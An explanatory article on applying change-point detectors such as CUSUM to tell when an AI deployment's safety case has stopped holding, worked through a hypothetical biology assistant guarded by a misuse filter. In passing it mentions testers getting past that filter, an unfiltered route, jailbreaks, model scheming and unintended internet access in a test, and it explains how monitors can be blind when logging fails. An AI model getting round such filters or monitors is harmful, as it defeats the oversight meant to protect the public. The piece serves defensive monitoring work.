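# Using change-point detection to tell when an AI deployment's safety argument no longer holds

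## What is a deployment safety argument, and how can it go out of date?

A deployment safety argument is a written case that an AI system is safe enough to release in a particular way to particular people. It contains claims about the system, evidence for those claims, and the assumptions that evidence depends on. Safety engineers call this a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and carmakers and healthcare took them up later. Since 2024 they have attracted interest for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both referred to them in their safety policies.

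A developer approves a release using what it knows at the time. The system then runs for months, during which the developer updates it, customers find new uses for it and attackers learn how it behaves. One of the safety argument's assumptions may stop being true without anyone noticing. Change-point detection is a family of statistical methods for detecting, as early as possible, that the pattern in a sequence of measurements has changed. Applied to a safety argument, it would involve taking daily measurements related to an assumption and raising an alarm when their pattern appears to change.

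### Claims, evidence, assumptions and scope

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, quotes a Ministry of Defence standard under which a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The same system, with the same test results, can therefore be safe in one setting and unsafe in another.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. An objective defines what "safe enough" means; the paper's example is a probability below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for evidence, such as a test result or an expert judgement, to support it. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds: the system version, who has access,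 which later changes the argument already allows for, how long it stays valid, and what it assumes.

An assumption is a statement about the system or the world that must be true for the argument to hold. An argument usually rests on more assumptions than a reader would guess. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a firm called RobotCorp that deploys an AI coding agent. RobotCorp's case relies on the underlying Gemini 2.5 agent as Google supplies it, the internet, the firm's own corporate functions and the state of the law, but does not itself provide assurance about any of them.

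Suppose a company has built an assistant for biology research, and its release board must decide whether to sell access. The objective is that the assistant should not make a biological attack noticeably more likely. The developers argue that a person without laboratory training would gain little, because the assistant cannot guide them through the whole process of making a weapon. A trained person might gain from help with single steps, so a filter (a second model that reads every exchange) blocks requests for that help. Hired testers eventually got past the filter, but this cost about $200,000, more than the attackers the company has in mind could spend. Few customers would try in any case, since nearly all of them work at universities and drug companies. The board approves the release on four assumptions.

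| Assumption | Support on the day of approval | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon | Trials with volunteers, graded by experts | Further training, a new tool, a better way of prompting |
| Users are mostly researchers at universities and drug companies | The customer list | A cheap consumer plan, resale of accounts |
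| Attackers have at most a few people and $50,000 | Analysts' study of past plots | A richer sponsor, or cheaper methods of attack |
| The filter runs on all traffic | A configuration check | A new route into the system, a switch in the wrong position |

The assumptions depend on one another. If the filter doesn't run on a tenth of the traffic, anyone who finds that tenth can avoid the $200,000 cost of beating the filter.

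### Three ways an argument fails

*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) describes how evidence becomes weaker in safety-critical engineering. The evidence may reflect an old version of the product, or old assumptions about how and where people operate it. Evidence about AI systems becomes outdated quickly in both ways.

Sometimes a safety argument goes out of date because the system has changed. A careful developer will test a retrained model again, but new tools are easier to overlook because the model itself stays the same. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities needed for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One of those abilities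 is situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. The reviewers point out that memory, retrieved documents and web access can supply this knowledge during use, even if tests of the bare model found little of it. Similarly, a web browser and a link to laboratory suppliers could enable the biology assistant to do more than its safety argument assumes. The reviewers also note that some of the abilities underlying situational awareness and stealth make a product more useful, so a developer improving its product is also undermining its own assumption that the model lacks them.

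A safety argument can also go out of date because the world changes while the system stays the same. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes attackers who use AI to work faster and attack more of a target's systems with fewer resources. A similar development could invalidate the biology assistant's safety argument even if the $50,000 figure is still correct, if $50,000 now buys the work that cost the testers $200,000. The AI that lowers the price could come from a different company.

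The remaining possibility is that an assumption was false from the start and the developer only now finds out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports such a case: for eleven months the filters did not run on one route into Anthropic's models, and the company later corrected a risk rating it had published during that time. Sometimes the evidence against an assumption is already public when the developer publishes its argument. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case relied on the claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues answered with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which required no skill at deception. One faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

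Change detection is suited to catching changes in the system or the world. It catches an assumption that was always false only by accident, because a detector compares new data with older data. If the filter never ran on some route, the older data already contain the gap, so there is no change to detect. Someone may happen to switch the filter on for an unrelated reason and wonder why the number of blocked requests has jumped, or an attacker may exploit the gap so heavily that the misuse shows up elsewhere. More often, somebody has to check past records to find the problem. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that models in one Anthropic test had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records.

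### Approval as a snapshot

Every approval has an evidence cutoff, a date after which new facts could not influence it. Some developers state the date. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which serve much the same purpose as a safety case, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each one to describe the situation on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. Reports appear every three to six months, so the evidence in the latest one may be seven months old by the time the next comes out. The August 2026 report had a coverage date of July 15, and Zvi remarks that such a lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

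The policy narrows the gap by requiring additional analyses between regular reports. Anthropic must produce one when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Both triggers concern the company's own models, so a change in who uses them or a fall in the cost of an attack would have to wait for the next regular report.

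An argument can also run out of scope while every statement in it remains true. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By April the company was running Claude Mythos Preview, which Zvi places several release cycles ahead of Opus 4.6, and the February argument simply did not reach that far. (The evaluator METR had a separate objection. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report did not adequately support its conclusion even for the models it covered. No amount of monitoring repairs an argument that was weak on the first day.)

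Google DeepMind extended its scheming argument to "immediate successors" of the model within four months. Barrett and colleagues object that this boundary is informal and not tied to anything measurable. They want developers to write down the conditions under which a safety case stops holding and the events that should reopen it, because otherwise even a well-built case "degrades silently".

Feakins and colleagues explain that in older industries, a safety case accompanies a system from the first design work until its retirement. Writing on AI safety cases instead concentrates on the decision to deploy and gives limited attention to the rest of the system's life. Feakins et al. cite an influential framework by Clymer and colleagues that ties a safety case to a "deployment window". Safety engineers criticize the resulting cases as "shelf-ware" when nobody opens them after approval, and as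 "paper safety" when they only ever served as a rubber stamp.

The criticism is fair about emphasis, though much of it concerns neglect of the period before release, when developers choose how to train a model. It is somewhat too strong about the period after release. Buhl and colleagues describe the safety case as a living document. If a case estimates how often a model refuses harmful requests, they want the developer to track the actual rate after deployment and to update the case at intervals or after events such as a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's restrictions). Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but call it brief. It lacks a rule for how far the refusal rate must fall, and over how many requests, before someone reopens the argument.

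Other fields have taken this idea further. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits Denney, Pai and Habli with the term "dynamic safety case", meaning a safety case that engineers keep revising using operational data. It also describes how makers of autonomous systems attach indicators with thresholds to their claims. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a proposal for automated vehicles, data from the road are the main reason to revise an argument, ahead of new laws and standards. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) leaves marked gaps in the argument for claims that can be confirmed only in operation, and uses some of those gaps to set up monitors. It is uncertain whether any of this scales to frontier AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026)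 lists the obstacles, including too much incoming evidence and a lack of common standards for handling it.

### The vocabulary of detection

Take the assumption that the filter runs on all traffic. Each day the company records the share of requests the filter blocked, and these daily figures form a data stream. While the filter covers all traffic, the share stays near two in a thousand, with small variation from day to day. The baseline is this usual level together with its usual variation.

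One Tuesday an engineer opens a new route for a mobile app and forgets to connect the filter. A fifth of all requests now pass unfiltered, and the share of blocked requests falls to about 1.6 in a thousand. Tuesday is the change point, the moment at which the stream stops behaving like its baseline. Nobody knows this at the time, and one day's figure could easily be chance. A detector is a rule that the company applies to the stream every day and that raises an alarm once the evidence of a change is strong enough. If the alarm comes on the following Monday, the detection delay is six days. If it comes in a week when the filter was working everywhere and few people happened to ask for anything it would block, it is a false alarm. A more sensitive rule shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

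Periodic review, in which people re-examine the whole argument on a schedule, is much slower than monitoring here. With a review every six months, and a mistake equally likely on any day, the unfiltered route would stay open for three months on average, and longer if the reviewers did not think to check it. But monitoring covers only what somebody decided in advance to measure, while a reviewer can question anything, including a premise that was never true. Developers that install monitors still need reviews, because the two methods catch different failures.

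A monitor can also miss a failure because its data are incomplete. Suppose the engineer's mistake had switched off logging on the mobile route as well. Those requests would never have entered the count, the blocked share would have stayed at two in a thousand, and the monitor would have raised no alarm. The absence of an alarm is therefore evidence that the filter is running only if the company has separate grounds for thinking that its count is complete. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes that a monitor should class each condition as established, violated or unknown, with missing or outdated evidence counting as unknown.

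Even quick detection is not always enough. The same paper points out that periodic checks alone cannot protect an assumption that may fail just before an irreversible act. For example, if a user obtains a dangerous protocol through the mobile app on Wednesday and the alarm goes off on Monday, the user still has the protocol.

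## How does a change-point detector work?

A change-point detector converts each new measurement into a number showing how strongly the measurement indicates that something has changed rather than stayed the same, and keeps a running score of those numbers. The best-known detector, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), needs one line of arithmetic a day. E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published it in 1954 for inspecting factory output, and ISO's *Control charts* (2021) sets out standard procedures for using it.

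The biology assistant's safety argument assumed that few customers would try to get help with a weapon. To monitor this, the company randomly samples 10,000 conversations a day, and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) flags those in which the user seems to want such help. At baseline, it flags 0.1% of the sample, or about ten conversations a day. The company wants to know soon if the flagged share doubles to 0.2%.

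### Turning a count into evidence

If the share of flagged conversations has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, a given conversation is twice as likely to be flagged as it was at baseline. Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities the likelihood ratio. They take its natural logarithm so that they can add the evidence from separate observations instead of multiplying it. A flagged conversation therefore contributes ln 2, or 0.693 nats, in favour of a change. An unflagged one is slightly less likely after a doubling (99.8% against 99.9%), so it contributes about −0.0010015 nats.

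For a day with k flags, the total is

evidence = 0.693k − 0.0010015 × (10,000 − k) ≈ 0.694k − 10.015.

The two terms balance at 14.4 flags, so a day with 14 or fewer counts against a doubling and a day with 15 or more counts for it. A day with 21 flags gives 4.56 nats, so it is about 96 times as probable after a doubling as before (e to the power 4.56).

At baseline the evidence averages −3.07 nats a day. After the doubling it averages +3.87, which is the stream's information per day. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), explains that the log-likelihood ratio always averages below zero before a change and above zero after it, as long as the two patterns differ, so a detector only has to detect when the accumulated evidence starts to drift upwards.

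### Adding the evidence up

CUSUM keeps one number, S, which starts at zero. Each day the company computes

S = max(0, S + today's evidence)

and raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Below is a week in which the share of flagged conversations doubles at the start of day 5.

| Day | Flags | Evidence | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | −4.5 | 0 |
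| 5 | 21 | +4.6 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 19 | +3.2 | 7.7 |
| 7 | 17 | +1.8 | 9.5 |

With a threshold of 5.75, the alarm comes on day 6, the second day of the change. Raising the threshold to 9.3 delays the alarm by one day, to day 7. If the baseline is right, a threshold of h guarantees an average of at least e^h days between false alarms, which is 314 days for the lower threshold and about thirty years for the higher one.

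Small changes take longer to detect without raising false alarms. Xie and colleagues plot a simulated series whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, which is too little to see by eye. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have given a false alarm at observation 112. The 60-observation delay was lucky. Each observation after the change provides only 0.005 nats of evidence on average, and the typical delay at a threshold of 2 is nearer 250 observations.

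Some CUSUM users prefer to work in counts, so they divide everything by 0.694, including the threshold, which turns the rule into S = max(0, S + flags − 14.43). Rogerson and Yamada use this form in *Approaches to Syndromic Surveillance When Data Consist of Small Regional Counts* to monitor respiratory infections in Boston. They choose the amount subtracted each period, called the reference value, to suit the size of rise they want to catch. To detect a fall, as with the blocked requests in the filter example, the company would compute the likelihood ratio for a lower rate and keep the rest of the procedure the same. It can run one sum for rises and another for falls.

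### Why the sum stops at zero

CUSUM grew out of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Wald's test also adds up log-likelihood ratios, but it has two thresholds and ends when the total reaches either one. The tester concludes that the alternative is true if the total reaches the upper threshold, and that the baseline is true if it reaches the lower one. This suits a factory deciding whether to accept a shipment, because the shipment is either good or bad throughout.

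A deployed system can be fine for months and then change. Suppose the company ran Wald's test on the flagged conversations, allowing a 1% chance of error in each direction, which puts the thresholds at about 4.6 and −4.6. The total would be −3.8 after one day and −5.5 after two. The test would end on day 2, three days before the change, with the conclusion that nothing was wrong.

Removing the lower threshold and letting the total run on doesn't help, because the longer a system behaves well, the longer the company would take to notice when it stops. After a hundred ordinary days the total would be about −307, and the doubling would need some 80 days just to bring it back to zero.

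Page's floor solves both problems. Whenever evidence for the baseline pushes the sum below zero, the company resets the sum to zero and in effect starts a new test the next day. A long good record therefore does not offset later evidence against the baseline.

This works for an unknown start time because S is the largest total of evidence from any possible starting day to the present, or zero if all the totals are negative. On day 7 of the example, the total is −2.8 for a change starting on day 1, 9.5 for day 5 and 5.0 for day 6, so S is 9.5. The recursion finds the largest total without trying every starting day. The best estimate of the change point is the day after S was last zero, which gives investigators a date to start from. In the example, this is day 5, which is correct. After investigators have dealt with an alarm, they can restart the sum from zero.

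### Comparison with a fixed daily limit

Many dashboards use a simpler rule, such as raising an alarm on any day with 19 or more flags. This is called a Shewhart chart. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) calls the version for counts "memory-less" because each day's decision depends only on that day's count.

With a fixed limit of 19 flags a day, chance alone causes a false alarm about once every 140 days at baseline. In the worked example, the fixed limit gives its alarm on day 5, a day before the CUSUM with the lower threshold, but that CUSUM gives far fewer false alarms. If the company lowers the CUSUM's threshold further, until both rules give false alarms about equally often, they are about equally fast, taking around 1.6 days on average to catch a doubling. Twenty flags a day is so far above ten that one day's count is often enough to detect the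 change, so including earlier days' counts helps little.

Now suppose the rate rises from 10 flags a day to 13. The CUSUM built for a doubling is the wrong tool for this. Thirteen is below its break-even point of 14.4, so the evidence still averages about −1 nat a day and the sum keeps falling back to zero. A CUSUM tuned to the smaller rise uses

evidence = 0.263k − 3.003,

which breaks even at 11.4 flags and collects 0.41 nats a day after the change. With a false alarm about every 140 days, it needs about 7.5 days on average to detect the rise. The fixed limit needs about 14, because even at the higher rate only 7% of days reach 19 flags. The CUSUM can use the many days with 13 or 15 flags, which the fixed limit ignores.

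Real data show the same pattern. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) applies both kinds of chart to escalator maintenance records, which contain a modest but lasting shift. The CUSUM had passed 5.5 by the 16th observation, which would trigger an alarm even at a threshold set to give one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. The Shewhart chart missed the shift even with a limit set to give one false alarm in 50 observations. In one of Rogerson and Yamada's Boston districts, which averaged 0.12 infections a day, four cases within six days set off an alarm. They note that the sum had already been rising slowly for months.

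Xie and colleagues report that, for a given rate of false alarms, Shewhart charts have the highest probability of catching a change at the moment it happens. They are therefore still the better choice when the likely failure is large and a single day of it does serious harm. A company can set a high daily limit to catch sudden jumps and run a CUSUM to catch smaller shifts, as long as it counts the false alarms from both.

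A weakness of CUSUM is that the user has to choose a size of change in advance. One remedy is to run several CUSUMs, each tuned to a different rise. Xie and colleagues describe another, the generalized likelihood ratio method, which takes the largest total over every possible starting day and size of change. This method generally has no simple daily update, so practitioners often restrict it to a window of recent days to save computation.

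### Moving averages and probabilities

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is easier to explain to a manager than a log-likelihood ratio. Each day's average might be 20% of that day's count plus 80% of the previous average, so older days gradually count for less. The limit is usually set above the baseline by three standard deviations of the average itself, which puts it at 13.2 for the flagged conversations. The method suits a team that wants a readable estimate of the current rate, or that cannot say what the changed state would look like, but it still needs a baseline to set the limit.

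Statisticians have proposed many elaborate charts with memory, but it is doubtful that they improve on simpler ones. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) examines CUSUM charts with extra alarm rules, such as one that sounds when two of three successive points pass a warning line. In a hundred million simulated runs, a plain CUSUM with a slightly adjusted reference value beat all of them.

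Another approach is to track the probability that a change has already happened, given all the data so far, and raise an alarm when it is high enough. Shiryaev (1963), in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, showed that this rule has the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. Bulinski, Gushchin and colleagues (2025), in *Albert Nikolaevich Shiryaev (on his 90th birthday)*, recount that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov drew Shiryaev into work on detecting "disorder" in a random process soon after Shiryaev joined the Steklov Institute in Moscow.

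The Shiryaev rule needs a prior, meaning a probability assigned before seeing the data. In the standard version the change has the same chance ρ of arriving on each day, provided it has not arrived yet. The company then updates the odds of a change every day:

new odds = (old odds + ρ) / (1 − ρ) × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the company expects such a change about once a year, so that ρ is 1/365. In the example, the probability of a change stays below 0.1% for the first four days and then rises to 21%, 87% and 97%. A release board can weigh this probability directly against the drawbacks of acting. But the probability depends on the prior. If the company expects a change once in ten years, the same counts give 3%, 39% and 79%.

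Past breakdowns may provide a reasonable prior for when a machine will wear out, but there is often little evidence for estimating when the users of a new AI product will change. A fixed daily chance of change also fits poorly when a company ships updates on known dates, although the prior could assign a higher chance to those days.

The Shiryaev–Roberts rule avoids choosing ρ. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, derive it by dividing Shiryaev's odds by ρ and letting ρ shrink towards zero. What remains is a statistic R, with the update

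R = (1 + R) × likelihood ratio.

CUSUM uses only the largest likelihood ratio across the possible starting days, whereas R sums them all. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky connect the rule with monitoring in which the change comes long after monitoring begins and the operator restarts the detector after every false alarm. These conditions fairly describe a deployment that runs for years.

Here is how the four statistics move around the change, with the once-a-year prior for the last column.

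| Day | Flags | CUSUM | EWMA | Shiryaev–Roberts | Probability of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.01 | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 21 | 4.6 | 12.1 | 97 | 21% |
| 6 | 19 | 7.7 | 13.5 | 2,340 | 87% |
| 7 | 17 | 9.5 | 14.2 | 14,000 | 97% |

The moving average crosses its limit on day 6. A Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of A guarantees an average of at least A days between false alarms, so the thresholds matching the two CUSUMs are 314 and about 10,900. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, R, crosses them on days 6 and 7, the same days the CUSUMs raise their alarms. For a change this clear, it matters little which method with memory is used. CUSUM is a sensible default because it needs no prior and statisticians later proved that Page's rule of thumb has strong guarantees on detection delay.

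### Alarms for deployed language models

Applying these methods to language models is a recent idea. The statistician Yao Xie, who co-wrote the 2021 survey, makes the fullest case for it in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026). Most work on the reliability of language models concerns whether a particular answer is good. Xie argues that operators of a deployed system should also ask whether its behaviour has changed. Its users may change, and so may the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools and its refusal policy.

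Xie proposes a procedure close to the worked example. The operator scores each completed interaction for a property such as safety or agreement with human corrections, estimates how the scores normally behave, and runs an online detector on the sequence. After an alarm, the operator might audit the system, return to an earlier configuration or suspend one feature. If the operator had published a guaranteed error rate, Xie proposes suspending the guarantee and rebuilding it under the new conditions. By the same reasoning, a safety argument that relied on the old error rate should also be suspended and rebuilt.

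Xie's paper makes an argument without reporting a trial, but other work suggests that the problem is real. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared companies that host the same openly available models. One host's copy of Llama 3.3 70B was close to normal on knowledge questions but badly degraded on multi-step reasoning. The researchers also looked for the cheapest host with acceptable quality and availability for each model and task. Within 13 days, that host had changed in 4 of 17 cases, mostly because of rate limits, recovered availability or a host leaving the market, and occasionally because quality had declined. Their system certifies a host for a task before sending it traffic and then keeps checking, because quality can decline after the first test.

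Xie also warns against treating interactions as independent, and the arithmetic for the flagged conversations makes that assumption. If a determined user rephrased one request twenty times in an afternoon, the count would jump although the customer base had not changed. False alarms would then be more frequent than the threshold was set to allow. The company could reduce this problem by counting users with at least one flag. More generally, it can calculate each day's likelihood ratio given what happened on the days before. A moving baseline can also cause false alarms. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found that fixed limits gave repeated false alarms as simulated AI agents learned from one another.

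Improving the score may help more than improving the detector. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, took up Xie's proposal on a smaller scale, trying to detect where a model starts making things up within a single answer. Itkin measured delay in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces, and allowed one false alarm per hundred tokens. A simple linear score with no memory took 31 tokens to react. A more flexible score, also without memory, took 18, and a neural network that accumulated evidence took 11 to 13. So most of the improvement came from scoring each token better. These delays cover only the hallucinations that the detectors caught, and every detector missed more than two-thirds of all hallucinations.

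The same holds for the flagged conversations. If the classifier had been less precise and flagged 40 more harmless conversations every day, the same ten extra attempts would raise the count from 50 to 60 instead of from 10 to 20. The information per day would fall from 3.87 nats to 0.94, so a CUSUM would need about four times as long to gather the same evidence.

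## How should detection delay be weighed against false alarms?

Raising a detector's threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection, and the added delay is longer when the data stream provides less information about the change per day. With several nats a day, a detector can go years between false alarms and still catch a change within days. With only a fraction of a nat per quarter, any threshold gives either too many false alarms or too long a delay, so the company does better to put an expiry date on the approval.

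### Average run length and worst-case delay

The average run length is the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. Page proposed it in the 1954 paper that introduced CUSUM. False alarms come at irregular intervals, so a detector with an average run length of ten years still has about a 10% chance of raising one in its first year.

A release board might prefer to limit the probability of ever having a false alarm. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that this is incompatible with a finite average run length. If nothing ever changes, a detector with a finite average run length is certain to give a false alarm eventually, even if it takes 10,000 observations. Keeping the lifetime probability of a false alarm low requires more evidence for later changes. With one natural choice of weights, a change on day 365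 may need 11.8 nats more evidence than under a constant threshold.

Delay is harder to define, because it depends on when the change comes and where the sum stands then. If a few busy days have already pushed the sum up, the alarm comes sooner. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the mathematician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no detector with a given average run length has the shortest delay for every date of change. Lorden therefore proposed in 1971 to judge detectors by their worst-case delay, the average delay when the date of change and the data before it are both the least favourable.

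For CUSUM, the least favourable history is one that leaves the sum at zero, its minimum. The worst-case delay is therefore the same whatever the date of the change, and *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) notes that one can calculate it as if the change had come at the start. Xie and colleagues call Lorden's measure pessimistic, but it is only mildly so for the flagged conversations, because their sum is at zero on about nine baseline days in ten.

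### The shortest possible delay

Lorden proved that a detector with an average run length of A days has a worst-case delay of at least about

ln A / I1,

where I1 is the information per day after the change. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) sets out the conditions. The observations are independent, their distributions before and after the change are both known, and I1 is positive and finite. The result holds in the limit as A grows, so for short run lengths it is only a rough guide.

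CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new test every day and raising an alarm if any test's total evidence reaches ln A, because its sum is the largest of those totals. While nothing has changed, each test has at most a 1 in A chance of ever reaching ln A, and Lorden showed that the average wait for the first alarm is then at least A days. After a change, the test that started that day gains I1 nats a day on average, so it needs about ln A / I1 days to raise an alarm. The rest of the proof, which is harder, shows that no other detector can do substantially better when A is large.

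In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay at every average run length, not only in the limit as the run length goes to infinity, provided the user sets the threshold so that the average run length exactly equals the required value.

These optimality results concern the true log-likelihood ratio, as *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) points out, so they do not carry over to a detector that adds up some other score. They also depend on Lorden's measure of delay. When Moustakides and two colleagues instead compared average delays given that no alarm had come before the change, CUSUM was faster than the Shiryaev–Roberts rule for early changes and slower for late ones.

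### Formulas for everyday use

For planning, a company needs estimates that work at realistic run lengths. The statistician David Siegmund published a convenient pair in 1985, and Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use them for their simplicity. Converted into nats, they are

time between false alarms ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / I0

delay ≈ (h − 1 + e^−h) / I1.

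Here I0 is the average evidence per day against a change while the baseline holds. Siegmund derived the formulas for a shift in the average of normally distributed data, where I0 and I1 are equal. For the flagged conversations, I0 is 3.07 and I1 is 3.87, so applying the formulas to this data is a further approximation.

The h in these formulas is larger than the threshold the company sets. The sum usually jumps past its threshold, and Siegmund allows for this overshoot by adding 1.166 standard deviations of a single observation, or about 3 nats for the flagged conversations. The CUSUM with a threshold of 5.75 in the worked example therefore has an h of about 8.8, which gives a false alarm roughly every 2,000 days. The guaranteed minimum was only 314 days because it comes from an inequality, derived in *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), that ignores the overshoot.

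### Two streams compared

With one false alarm per 100 days, the formulas give a delay of about 1.2 days in detecting a doubling of the flagged conversations. With one false alarm per ten years, the delay is about 2.2 days, so the company can have 36 times fewer false alarms if it accepts one extra day of delay.

Suppose the company also evaluates the assistant once a quarter, and the change it worries about would shift the score by one standard deviation of the usual variation between tests. Each test would then provide half a nat, or about 0.0055 nats a day, which is roughly 1/700 of the daily rate from the flagged conversations.

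| Average time between false alarms | Delay for the flagged conversations | Delay for the quarterly score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 days | 4 months |
| 10 years | 2.2 days | 13 months |
| 100 years | 2.7 days | 26 months |

The calculated detection delays for the flagged conversations are slightly too short, because the formulas treat evidence as arriving continuously and the company gets it in daily batches. At one false alarm every 140 days, the formulas give a delay of 1.3 days, but the true average is about 1.6.

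The quarterly score also shows why Lorden's bound must be used with care. With forty tests between false alarms, ln A / I1 is 7.4 tests, or 22 months, while a CUSUM would take 13 months. This does not contradict the theorem, which describes run lengths far beyond forty observations, but the working formulas are a better guide for slow streams.

### What a false alarm is worth

Choosing a row of the table requires some idea of what false alarms and delays cost. Manufacturers have designed control charts this way since 1956, when Duncan published the first cost model for one. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use a later and fuller model by Lorenzen and Vance, which counts the costs of sampling, of bad output, of searching for a fault that does not exist, and of finding and repairing one that does. It also distinguishes factories that keep running during the search from those that stop. A company investigating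 an alarm about its assistant also has to choose whether to keep the assistant running.

A simpler calculation is enough to compare the two streams. It is made for this example and does not come from the literature. Let c_f be the cost of a false alarm, c_d the cost of each day that a change goes undetected, and λ the average number of changes per day. If the average run length is A, false alarms cost c_f / A per day. The delay is roughly ln A / I1 plus a constant, so undetected changes cost about λ × c_d × ln A / I1 per day, plus an amount that does not depend on A. Adding a day to A saves c_f / A² on false alarms and adds λ × c_d / (I1 × A) in delay. The total is lowest where these are equal, which gives

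A* = c_f × I1 / (λ × c_d).

Suppose a false alarm is as bad as one day of undetected change, and a change happens once a year. Then A* is 365 × 3.87, or about 1,400 days, for the flagged conversations, and 365 × 0.0055, or 2 days, for the quarterly score.

An average run length of two days makes no sense for a score that arrives every three months. In practice, the company would investigate after every test, whatever the score. A false alarm every ten years would be the right choice only if each one were as bad as five years of undetected change. Even then, with a detection delay of 13 months and a change every year, the next change would usually arrive before the company had noticed the previous one.

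An expiry date is a simpler alternative. If a thorough review counts as a loss equal to 30 days of undetected change, always finds any change, and follows every false alarm, the best fixed schedule is a review about every five months. The total loss over a year, from reviews and undetected changes together, is then equal to 148 days of undetected change. The best CUSUM on the quarterly score would give a false alarm about every six months and reduce the yearly loss only slightly, to about 145 days, before counting the tests themselves. A CUSUM on the flagged conversations would reduce it to about 3 days.

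All these inputs are guesses, but bad guesses matter much less for a data-rich stream. If the company misjudges the cost ratio by a factor of ten, its run length will be wrong by the same factor, which changes the delay by about 0.6 days for the flagged conversations and by more than a year for the quarterly score.

The formula is less reliable when a day of undetected change costs much more than a false alarm. If it costs a hundred times as much, A* for the flagged conversations falls to 14 days. The formula assumes that staff will investigate the fiftieth false alarm as carefully as the first. If they don't, frequent false alarms each cost more than c_f, and the company should choose a longer run length.

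### The cost of many monitors

A safety argument rests on many assumptions, so a company will want many monitors. If it runs 20, each with an average run length of ten years, one of them will give a false alarm about every six months. For one false alarm per ten years overall, each monitor needs an average run length of 200 years.

In general, K monitors need K times the run length each. The delay grows with the logarithm of the run length, so each monitor takes about

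ln K / I1

days longer to detect a change. For 20 monitors, ln K is 3.0 nats. That adds about 0.8 days for the flagged conversations and about a year and a half for the quarterly score.

The company can divide its false-alarm allowance unequally among its monitors. It could set the monitor on flagged conversations to one false alarm per hundred years, which adds half a day of delay compared with one per ten years, and leave nearly the whole allowance to slower streams. It could also drop monitors that have little chance of detecting anything in time, since every monitor it keeps uses some of the allowance.

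Dandapanthula and Ramdas turn this into a rule for a fixed period. Suppose an approval lasts 180 days, and the company runs five monitors and accepts a 10% chance of any false alarm during the approval. Each monitor's likelihood ratio must reach 5 × 180 / 0.1 = 9,000, or 9.1 nats, to raise an alarm. The guarantee holds even if the monitors are dependent, provided each one remains valid when the company also looks at the others. Allowing dependence matters for a safety argument because one event, such as a new consumer plan, can move several streams at once.

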